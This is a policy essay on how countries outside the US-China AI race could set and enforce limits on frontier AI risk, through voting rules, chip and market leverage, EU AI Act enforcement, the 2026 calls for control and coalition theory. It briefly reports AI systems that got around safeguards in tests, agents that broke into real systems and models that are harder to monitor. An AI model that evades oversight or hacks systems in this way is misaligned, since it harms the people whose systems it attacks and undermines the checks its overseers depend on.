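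The ozone treaty has a *double majority* rule, which requires separate majorities in two groups. Under rules that its members agreed in 1990, they can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers if two-thirds of them vote in favor, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The new limits bind even those who voted against them. In practice the members have relied on consensus, but the possibility of a vote presumably makes holding out less attractive.

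For AI, the two groups could be developer countries and outside countries. In the three-bloc example, the developers' cutoff is 3% and the median cutoff outside their bloc is 1%. The joint cutoff would be 1% if going ahead needed a majority in both groups, and 3% if stopping needed both majorities, as tightening the limits does in the ozone treaty. With only two developer countries, a majority of that group requires both, so either the United States or China could block any decision alone.

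*Citizens' assemblies* consult ordinary people instead of governments. Organisers choose members by lottery, and the members hear from experts, discuss a question for weeks and make recommendations. The Global Assembly of 2021 did this for climate change with 100 people from around the world. An assembly on AI chosen the same way would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans. It would suit a question that few people have thought about, such as what chance of extinction to accept in return for longer lives.

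With 100 members, though, a vote would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the choice of experts could sway the result. Members who heard mainly from Yann LeCun might reach a very different view from members who heard mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Governments can also ignore the outcome. France's president promised to pass on a national climate assembly's proposals unfiltered, but his government weakened or dropped many. For now, a global assembly would be most useful as a check on what governments claim their people want.

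### States, people, stakes and capability

Giving each state one vote follows the UN's principle that states are legally equal, and it avoids arguments about measurement. It also protects small countries, which larger ones might otherwise ignore. But Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, and two thirds of the UN's members could together have less than a tenth of the world's people.

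Counting people equally suits a risk of extinction better, because each person has one life to lose. But it would give the governments of populous countries a great deal of power. China would have about four times the weight of the United States, and its government would cast the votes of all 1.4 billion of its people.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. If the stake is a life, everyone counts equally. If the stake is the years a person has left, countries with younger populations should get more votes per person. The median age is about 18 in Nigeria and about 49 in Japan. If the stake is money, rich countries get most of the votes, which seems hard to justify when the main loss is life.

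The argument for the MIRI council is that a decision achieves nothing unless the states that can stop a training run carry it out, and that those states also know most about the technology. The International Monetary Fund works partly on this basis. The United States provides the most money and has about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block major decisions alone because they need 85%. This argument explains why developer states must agree to a rule, but it doesn't justify giving their citizens' lives more weight than other people's.

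It may be best to set the cutoff by population and leave enforcement to the developer countries and others able to help. The population median is the most attractive simple rule, because half the world's people would accept at least that much risk and half would accept no more. But it doesn't protect a minority that wants much less risk, such as the low-income bloc before the swap.

### Governments that do not speak for their people

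Any vote among governments assumes that they know and care what their people want. Submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue give some reason to doubt this. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. The other groups were organisations and individuals who chose to write in, so they may not represent the public either. Chatham House similarly finds that many developing countries care more about access to AI than about regulating it.

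The median can be distorted when officials report a different cutoff from the one their people would accept. If officials in the middle-income bloc wanted data centres and reported a cutoff of 2% when their people would accept only 1%, the joint cutoff would double to 2%. One remedy is to survey individuals and pool their answers across borders instead of using official positions, but no suitable survey exists yet. A body could also require each government to publish its cutoff and its reasons, so that journalists and opposition parties could at least challenge it.

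### False reports

Countries may also lie about their cutoffs. Under the population-weighted mean, the developers could report 11.8% instead of 3%, which would raise the joint cutoff from 1.2% to the 3% they want. The middle-income bloc could respond by reporting 0%, but the developers could then report 14.8% and get 3% again. A mean favours countries that want more risk, because they can report cutoffs far above 3% while no country can report one below zero.

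Using the median removes the reason to lie, as long as each country prefers a joint cutoff closer to its own and nobody pays for votes. If the developers reported 50%, the median person's cutoff would still be 1%. Unanimity with payments is much worse, because a country that exaggerates its fear can ask for more money.

It would be easier to lie about the probability of catastrophe than about the cutoff. A joint cutoff of 1% would not stop a company that put its model's risk at 0.5%, even if everyone else thought it was 5%. An independent body, possibly the UN's scientific panel, would have to make the estimate. But the panel reports findings only when there is broad scientific consensus, and there is none about the probability of an AI catastrophe. It could instead publish the median of its members' separate estimates, which one member could not easily distort.

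### Developers that refuse to be outvoted

Neither the United States nor China seems willing to let other countries limit its AI companies. In November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. Chatham House argues that Washington has no incentive to accept international limits when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot give outside inspectors access to secret model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

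If the developers in the example leave an agreement with a 1% cutoff, everyone is back at 3%. If they would stay for a 2% cutoff, the other blocs would do better to accept it, even though 80% of the world's people consider it too high. Great powers have insisted on such terms before. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council got vetoes because they would not have joined the UN without them.

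A developer country might still accept a limit if the limit also bound its rival. The United States could give up some freedom if China gave up as much, and each might trust inspectors from outside countries more than inspectors from the other. Outside countries would then have a role in enforcement, and perhaps some influence over the cutoff, before either developer was willing to let them outvote it.

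Outside countries could also ask for weaker powers than a veto. In Britain, the House of Lords cannot block most bills but can delay them by about a year. A majority of the world's people, voting through their governments or an assembly, could have a similar right to postpone a training run for six months while independent experts assessed it. Developers could agree to this more easily than to a ban, although a company in a close race would see a six-month delay as a serious setback. An ordinary majority could decide other matters from the start, such as when governments must report incidents or how to spend a safety fund.

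## Economic leverage of outside countries over AI developers

Developer countries refuse to let others outvote them, but their AI companies depend on machines, chips, money and customers from elsewhere. An outside country that can withhold one of these could ask for more safety in return. Several of the shares in the table are rough, and the times are judgements about how long a large developer could carry on as before if one were withheld.

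| Lever | Main holders | Share of the world total, unless stated | Time before it slows a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for the most advanced chips | Netherlands | All | A year or more, or months if servicing stops |
| Making the most advanced chips | Taiwan | About 90% | A few months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | About 80% in 2025 | A few months |
| Data-centre sites | Gulf states, Europe, Japan | 10–20% of computing capacity | At once for running sites, years for planned ones |
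| Capital | Gulf states, Europe, Japan | About a third of venture capital in American AI firms | The next funding round |
| Skilled workers | Many countries | About 30% of leading researchers | Years |
| Access to markets | EU, Japan, India and others | 58% of GDP, of which the EU has about 18 points | Months |

### Chipmaking machines

The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?* (2026). These machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Japan is nearly as important at the next step. Tokyo Electron makes almost all the equipment that coats silicon wafers for EUV printing, and Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals.

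ASML sells its machines to chipmakers, not to AI developers. If the Dutch government stopped exports, chipmakers would keep using the machines they have, and developers would see only slower growth in the supply of chips. Withholding spare parts and engineers would work faster because the machines need constant maintenance. Chipmakers could respond by stockpiling parts, and Washington could impose its own export rules. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that US rules already apply to some foreign equipment made with American technology.

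So far the Netherlands has used its position mainly in line with American policy. It blocked EUV exports to China from 2019 and restricted sales of older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines from January 2024, according to Takshashila Institution's *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026). A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban DUV sales to China and give allies 150 days to adopt the same controls or face unilateral American action. Silicon Canals reports that a House committee approved the bill in April 2026 and that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from the sales the bill would end. The Dutch government wants to keep control of its export policy, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with US over strict ASML export rules*.

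The Dutch government has trouble refusing US demands to restrict ASML's sales to China, and it would find it far harder to cut off Taiwan's TSMC, ASML's largest customer, for the sake of AI safety. ASML also makes up about a quarter of the value of the Amsterdam stock exchange. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* adds that the case for European leverage depends on Europe being able to act as one on export controls.

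### Chips and memory

TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, according to the Atlas Institute (2025). Taiwan could refuse to supply developers that ignored safety standards, but their existing data centres would keep running. Suppose a developer's computing power normally doubles each year. A year without new chips would leave it with half the computing power it expected, which would delay its next model, but it could still train models as large as its current ones.

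Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, so it is very unlikely to embargo American companies. If it did, developers could turn to TSMC's factories in Arizona, or to Samsung and Intel. These alternatives would take years to expand, since a single plant often costs more than $10 billion.

High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data fast enough to keep it running. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the only other large supplier is the American company Micron. Micron couldn't replace the Korean supply quickly, but the US government could reserve Micron's output for American developers. South Korea also depends on American troops for its defence against North Korea.

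Even a successful embargo would weaken as customers found other suppliers. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own producers, as Liu describes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026). China is trying to do the same with lithography and had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by late 2025. Because a supplier may be able to make a serious threat only once, it should ask for something lasting, such as permanent inspections, instead of a short delay.

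### Data centres, energy and capital

ECFR's *Capability club* says the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and Epoch AI's figures suggest they host a little over 80% of AI computing. A host government elsewhere could cut the power to a data centre within a day, but the developer could move its most important work to the United States. Refusing permission for new sites might matter more in the long run if American power grids can't keep up with demand.

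Gulf funds could decline to invest, or invest only in companies that accept independent audits. A developer would be affected when it next needed money, and would probably look for American investors instead. The funds would give up their expected profits, and their governments might lose access to American chips for their data centres.

### Skilled workers

The United States and China have nearly 70% of the world's leading AI researchers, according to Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, and many of those in America grew up elsewhere. Democracies can't forbid their citizens to work abroad, but they could offer them well-paid jobs in public AI safety laboratories. Developers could respond by raising salaries, and the hiring would take years to have an effect. It is a weak threat, but it carries little risk of retaliation and produces useful safety research even if developers don't change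 their behavior.

### What the EU can require

Outside countries have gone furthest in setting conditions for selling AI in their markets. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for and reduce risks such as loss of control, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These extra duties also apply to openly released models, Arab48 notes, which is important for Chinese developers that publish their models.

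The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

A company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU (illustrative figures), would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. Losing the European market would cost it $10 billion a year. A rich company might treat the fine as a cost of doing business, but it could not easily ignore the threat of exclusion.

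### What the EU has done so far

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. In one set, it asked developers about safety, security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

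On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies do report incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

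By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined a frontier developer or restricted a frontier model under these rules. It had held the power to do so for only four months, so this is weak evidence that it never will. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and several researchers urge the Commission to be ready to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also warn that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

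The EU has shown that it will ban some AI products. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale and use of systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and breaches can cost companies up to 7% of turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). That ban costs frontier developers little. Excluding a leading general-purpose model would be much harder, because European businesses would lose access to it.

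### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Few other outside countries have comparable powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of official sources in 19 countries and the EU, conducted between 8 June and 30 July 2026, that found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills dealing with general-purpose AI. The researchers sorted the relevant provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

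Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven covered all four, but only five of those had more than one provision in each. Only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. The EU alone legally required developers to evaluate their models, though South Korea's binding duties to assess and manage risk also apply to developers. Japan and Kenya covered all four areas without any binding law, Chile and Nigeria had only proposals, and South Africa had no provisions.

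Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system is able to do, so authorities must usually wait for someone to misuse a model before they can act. The sample was not random, and the researchers based their categories partly on EU law, which makes the EU's rules look more complete. They did not measure whether anyone obeys the rules. Several countries may soon add binding rules. Britain, for example, is considering a law on reporting serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

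### Making access to combined markets conditional

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers use their combined markets as leverage over AI companies. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), the countries would admit only companies that met agreed safety requirements, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members as possible participants. Together, these countries produce somewhat more than a quarter of world GDP, about as much as the United States.

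A threat to shut an AI developer out of a market may work only if enough countries join it. Suppose a company has a turnover of $50 billion, and proper testing would delay its new model everywhere and cost it $12 billion in lost sales. If only the EU required the testing, the company would give up the $10 billion it earns there rather than accept the delay. It would accept if the EU and other countries, together worth $15 billion in sales, all required the testing. But if two members worth $2 billion each dropped out, only $11 billion would be at stake and the company would refuse. Each member would be tempted to drop out, since it could attract investment by admitting the model early while the others kept up the pressure.

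Companies can also sell a model elsewhere first and bring it to the stricter market later. In 2024, Meta decided not to release a new version of its Llama model in the EU because of uncertainty about the rules. To prevent this, members could require testing before a model's first release anywhere. They would also need new laws, because among LaForge and Orr's candidates only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate models.

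Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over how far one market's rules spread. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra paperwork, so other countries gain nothing. The other side points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would be expensive. Other countries seem more likely to benefit from rules that change how a model is trained than from rules that require documents and warnings added afterwards.

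### Models that are never sold abroad

Outside countries can restrict an AI company's sales in their markets, but this does not give them control over what the company trains. A company could train a dangerous model and use it only inside its own data centres, for example to speed up its research, and the model could still escape or help someone build a weapon. The Medicare breach involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The AI Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, and a model used only internally may never meet that condition.

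Outside countries could gain some leverage over models that are never sold by attaching conditions to the company instead of the model. A developer that wanted to sell anything in their combined markets would have to let auditors examine all its large training runs, including those for internal models. This would work on a company that earned a large share of its revenue abroad, unless it expected an internal model to be worth more than all its foreign sales. It would not work on a secret government project with no foreign customers. The leverage may be weakest over the most dangerous models, because those are likely to look the most valuable.

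### Retaliation and dependence

The main sceptic is Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (Leicht), he accepts that conditions on entering a vital market can change how companies develop AI. But he expects developers to use their own economic power and turn to the US government for help whenever a rule becomes a real burden. He also argues that such rules work best when politicians pay little attention to them, and AI is now one of the most closely watched subjects in politics. He agrees that chip suppliers have leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal".

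The United States has many ways to retaliate. Brookings lists licence conditions on advanced processors, stricter terms for cloud services, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through military alliances. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 70% of Europe's cloud computing, so without them many European hospitals, banks and ministries could not work normally. Even Japan's Noetra project, which aims to build Japanese models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 American Nvidia processors.

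Retaliation would hurt the United States too. When the American directive of June 2026 barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, Brookings reports. A long trade war over AI would also cut American companies off from Korean memory chips and Dutch chipmaking machines. Brookings therefore sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides and advises middle powers not to use their supplies as leverage.

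Standing firm has occasionally worked. President Trump threatened to take Greenland by force but settled for a security pact after Europe prepared trade counter-measures and financial markets reacted badly, according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*. But European governments had an obvious reason to take risks for Greenland, because it is part of the Danish kingdom. It is harder to explain to voters why they should risk their jobs for a small cut in the probability of a catastrophe.

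An outside country that uses its leverage also bears the cost of doing so, while other countries share the benefit. In the earlier illustration, a catastrophe would cost the world $9,900 trillion. The Netherlands, with about 1% of world output, would bear about $99 trillion of the loss. If an embargo on chipmaking machines cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth $99 billion to the Dutch and $9.9 trillion to the world. A selfish Dutch government would refuse to impose the embargo if it cost the country $150 billion, even though the world would gain 66 times as much. Other countries could solve this by sharing the cost, but the Dutch would need the money, and probably military guarantees, before they acted.

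The embargo might also fail to reduce the risk. If it slowed only American companies, Chinese ones could catch up, and a closer race might make both sides less careful. Market rules have an advantage here because they can treat developers from both countries alike. But Europe would lose some of AI's benefits if the best models were unavailable there. European or Chinese models could replace them for many purposes, so Europeans would lose less by excluding them, and the threat to do so would be more credible.

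### Leverage used to speed development

Many outside countries use their position to get more AI sooner. Chatham House notes that the United Arab Emirates became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build giant data centres. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, the Netherlands and the EU are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on minerals, chips and AI. Secure supplies of chips and energy help American developers build larger systems sooner.

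The research organisation Forethought has published a plan for middle powers whose first goal is guaranteed access to advanced AI. Under the plan, these countries would host data centres, invest in American developers and help the United States stay ahead of China, while keeping the option of sending their chips to China if Washington cut them off. They would demand a slowdown only if the United States seemed about to dominate the world. Forethought concedes that their leverage shrinks as they wait. By the time they demanded a slowdown, they would also have spent years helping to build the systems they feared, and the threat to supply China could intensify the AI race.

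Other proposals would have middle powers build frontier models themselves. According to Reed, Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could do this for about $500 billion over four years. This would give them authority over some frontier training and a way to resist American pressure. It would also add another competitor to the race, and as developers these countries would have the same reasons as the United States and China to accept risk on everyone else's behalf.

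## Coalitions and treaties among governments outside the race

Outside countries have good reason to look for partners, because using economic leverage alone is expensive. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the most visible attempt so far to bring these countries together.

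### The call for control of frontier AI

The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 initial signatories, who represent the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) These countries produce roughly 15% of world output and have about 6% of the world's people.

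The signatories point to recent cases in which AI systems got around safeguards in tests and broke into real computer systems. They make three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
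- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

The call does not openly ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. It is also not binding and leaves the thresholds to later negotiations, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

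The signatories also want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. That aim probably made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign the call, but it can conflict with the demand for testing, because testing delays the products that poorer countries hope to use.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some of them may have preferred to lead their own initiative. This explanation fits Britain, which wants to set AI safety standards through the G20, and France, which produced its own declaration in November.

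Some critics think the call will take too long to have any effect. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, says that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could use existing anti-hacking laws and threaten executives with prison. That would be faster, but countries such as Kenya would depend on European and American prosecutors.

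### What followed by December 2026

By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

France issued its declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments among the first signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format.

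The Paris Call contains no shared limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Treasury secretary joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The published texts also differ on verification, a sensitive point. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Canadian version omits it.

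On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. President Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, and that companies should have to accept its principles before entering a market (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

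Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. It would help countries build their own safety systems, which many lack. Head Topics cites a count of 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to switch off any AI system it buys. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the summit's final declaration names no donors for a proposed fund of about $3 billion to build AI capacity, and that there is no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

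More governments have joined, but the UN's proposal is less ambitious than the original call. In September the signatories wanted to explore an institution that could enable verification. The framework proposed in November would leave each country to build its own safety system and would not limit what developers may train.

### Four strategies for a middle power

A middle power can align itself with a developer country, build its own AI, bargain for guaranteed access to foreign models, or press for restraint. Many governments combine these strategies. The United Arab Emirates, for example, signed the September call and is a partner in the American Stargate data-centre programme.

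Aligning with the United States is the easiest choice for its allies, but it leaves them dependent on decisions in Washington. In June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic gave governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to its Mythos model, a US directive cut off foreign users. The directive has since been lifted. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

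The best strategy may depend on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, describes four scenarios based on the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the best systems are than open or cheap alternatives.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
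| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If the premium is small, a country can use open models and has little need to bargain for access. It gains most by adopting AI quickly, and it loses more by delaying when progress is fast. If the premium is large, access becomes valuable and a developer's government can ration it. In Chokepoint World, Winter-Levy and his co-authors expect Washington to sharply restrict the most powerful systems. They think the best option for some middle powers may be to control part of the supply chain, so that the United States would hesitate to cut them off. They consider such leverage useful in almost every scenario.

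Persuading two governments to slow down would achieve less if the premium is small, because many companies could build nearly the same system. If the premium is large, only a few projects would need to stop, but their governments would have the most to lose by stopping them. A country also has to choose how to use its leverage. If the Netherlands traded secure supplies of chipmaking machines for guaranteed access to American models, it could hardly threaten to withhold those machines for the sake of safety.

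In 2025, authors from the AI safety organisations ControlAI and Conjecture published one of the most ambitious plans for restraint, in which middle powers would form a coalition against superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China. Members would restrict AI trade with countries that stayed out, and respond to dangerous research with sanctions that could grow into complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence, although training a model is not an armed attack under current law. The authors hope that staying out would harm the superpowers enough that they would eventually join.

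Their agreement would take effect once its members had at least a fifth of world output and population. The 20 countries in the September call would fall short on both measures, but adding India would put them over the population threshold and close to the output threshold. Acting early enough may be harder, because the authors concede that even full economic isolation might not stop a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach.

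### Whether outsiders can influence American policy

Leicht, the Carnegie fellow who doubts that middle powers can use their economic leverage, also doubts that diplomacy will work. He sees no way a US government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because the issue is too polarised and strategically important, and defying foreigners is an easy way to win votes. He thinks the UN has no real power over issues on which a major power disagrees.

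Leicht calls the ControlAI and Conjecture plan "admirably honest" about what restraint from outside would take, but says it gives members no way to back out and large rewards for defecting. He also thinks such campaigns do harm, because American opponents can dismiss AI safety as a European import, and governments short of money will distrust advisers who ask them to put the world's interests before their own. He would rather have middle powers strengthen their defences against misuse and prepare for the loss of jobs and revenue to American companies. If that made them strong enough, he thinks they might one day influence AI development.

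One reply is that outside countries don't need to dictate anything to the US government if they can persuade companies directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the US government did not. This supports the reply only modestly, since the companies may have promised little beyond what they already planned to do.

American policy could also change. Most Americans already say AI is developing too fast, and a worse accident could lead a president to look for an international agreement. Governments could then act sooner if they had a draft treaty ready. The ozone treaty of 1987 built on a framework convention that governments had signed two years earlier, though in that case the United States was already in favour.

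Leicht's alternative is most convincing for misuse. National defences would do little against a permanent loss of control over AI, so a government that feared this would still have a reason to seek influence over developers, even if its chances were poor. The evidence so far supports Leicht on coercion, as no outside government appears to have forced either developer country to change its policy on frontier AI.

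### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows that a majority of states can negotiate and adopt a treaty without the countries that create the danger. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks, as did nearly all of the United States' allies. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the text, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

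The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it. The United States had urged members to withdraw. By late 2025, 74 states had joined and about 25 more had signed without ratifying. Sweden voted for the text but decided not to sign it, after reported American warnings about military cooperation.

The treaty has had no visible effect on arsenals. The number of warheads in the world has fallen slightly since 2021, but only because the United States and Russia have been dismantling old ones. China's stockpile grew from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 600 in 2025.

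The treaty may have had some effect on norms. In 2018 the Dutch pension fund ABP decided to sell its investments in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, and five months later the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, called such threats "inadmissible". The treaty's contribution to this is hard to judge, because Russia's threats during its invasion of Ukraine had alarmed many governments that opposed a ban.

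The Netherlands and Singapore both signed the September call on AI. Of its 20 original signatories, only Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa have joined the nuclear ban. Many of the others are American allies that refused to outlaw weapons they believe protect them. They could support the AI call without giving up any protection. If their armies come to depend on American AI, they may oppose strict limits on it for the same reason they oppose the nuclear ban.

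Outside countries have some leverage over AI that they lacked over nuclear weapons, because AI companies want foreign customers. A treaty among these countries could set the conditions for selling in their markets. Members of the nuclear ban treaty had no such trade to withhold, since nuclear-armed states do not sell them warheads.

### Why coalitions hold or break

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that 20 similar countries could each keep unsafe AI products out of their markets. Each country that does so bears a cost of 10 and provides extra safety worth 3 to every one of the 20 countries, including itself. If all of them act, each gains 20 × 3 − 10 = 50. But if one country drops out and the others continue, it saves 10 and loses only 3, so it gains 57.

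In this example, only a coalition of four is stable. Each member's net gain is 4 × 3 − 10 = 2. If one left, the remaining three would stop as well, because each would gain only 9 at a cost of 10. In a larger coalition, a country can leave and expect the rest to continue. The coalition therefore stays small even though all 20 countries would be far better off in a large one.

A treaty that took effect only after all 20 had joined would remove this temptation at the start, since no country could benefit without joining. ControlAI and Conjecture use a lower threshold, partly so that the first members don't take on the treaty's burdens before the coalition is strong enough to matter. But the temptation would return once the treaty was in force. If one country left, the other 19 would still gain 47 each by continuing, so their threat to give up would not be believable.

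Benefits that only members receive can hold a larger coalition together. In the example, these benefits must be worth more than the 7 a country gains by leaving. Members could share testing laboratories or promise to help one another if the United States imposed tariffs.

Side deals could still break up such a coalition. If the benefits for members are worth 9, each country gains only 2 more by staying than by leaving. A developer country could tempt one away by offering it access to a model worth slightly more than 2, and the other 19 would then lose a total of 57. They could outbid the developer, but only if they heard about the offer in time and agreed on how much each would contribute.

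Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. If one of them thinks that each country's action is worth 1 instead of 3, it expects to gain 9 by leaving, and benefits worth 9 no longer give it a reason to stay. A coalition could sensibly begin with testing, because governments that fear a catastrophe and those that doubt it can both want to see the results. Members would disagree again when a popular model failed a test and some of them wanted to use it anyway.

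Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They acknowledge that methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. Rendall and colleagues ask whether states would accept the monitoring any such agreement needs, and suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums as an early step.

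A coalition can also break up when outside threats grow. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, all signatories of the September call, left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. Countries that had agreed to do without a powerful kind of AI could likewise change their minds if a hostile neighbour began to use it.

### The Geneva summit and Britain's G20 presidency

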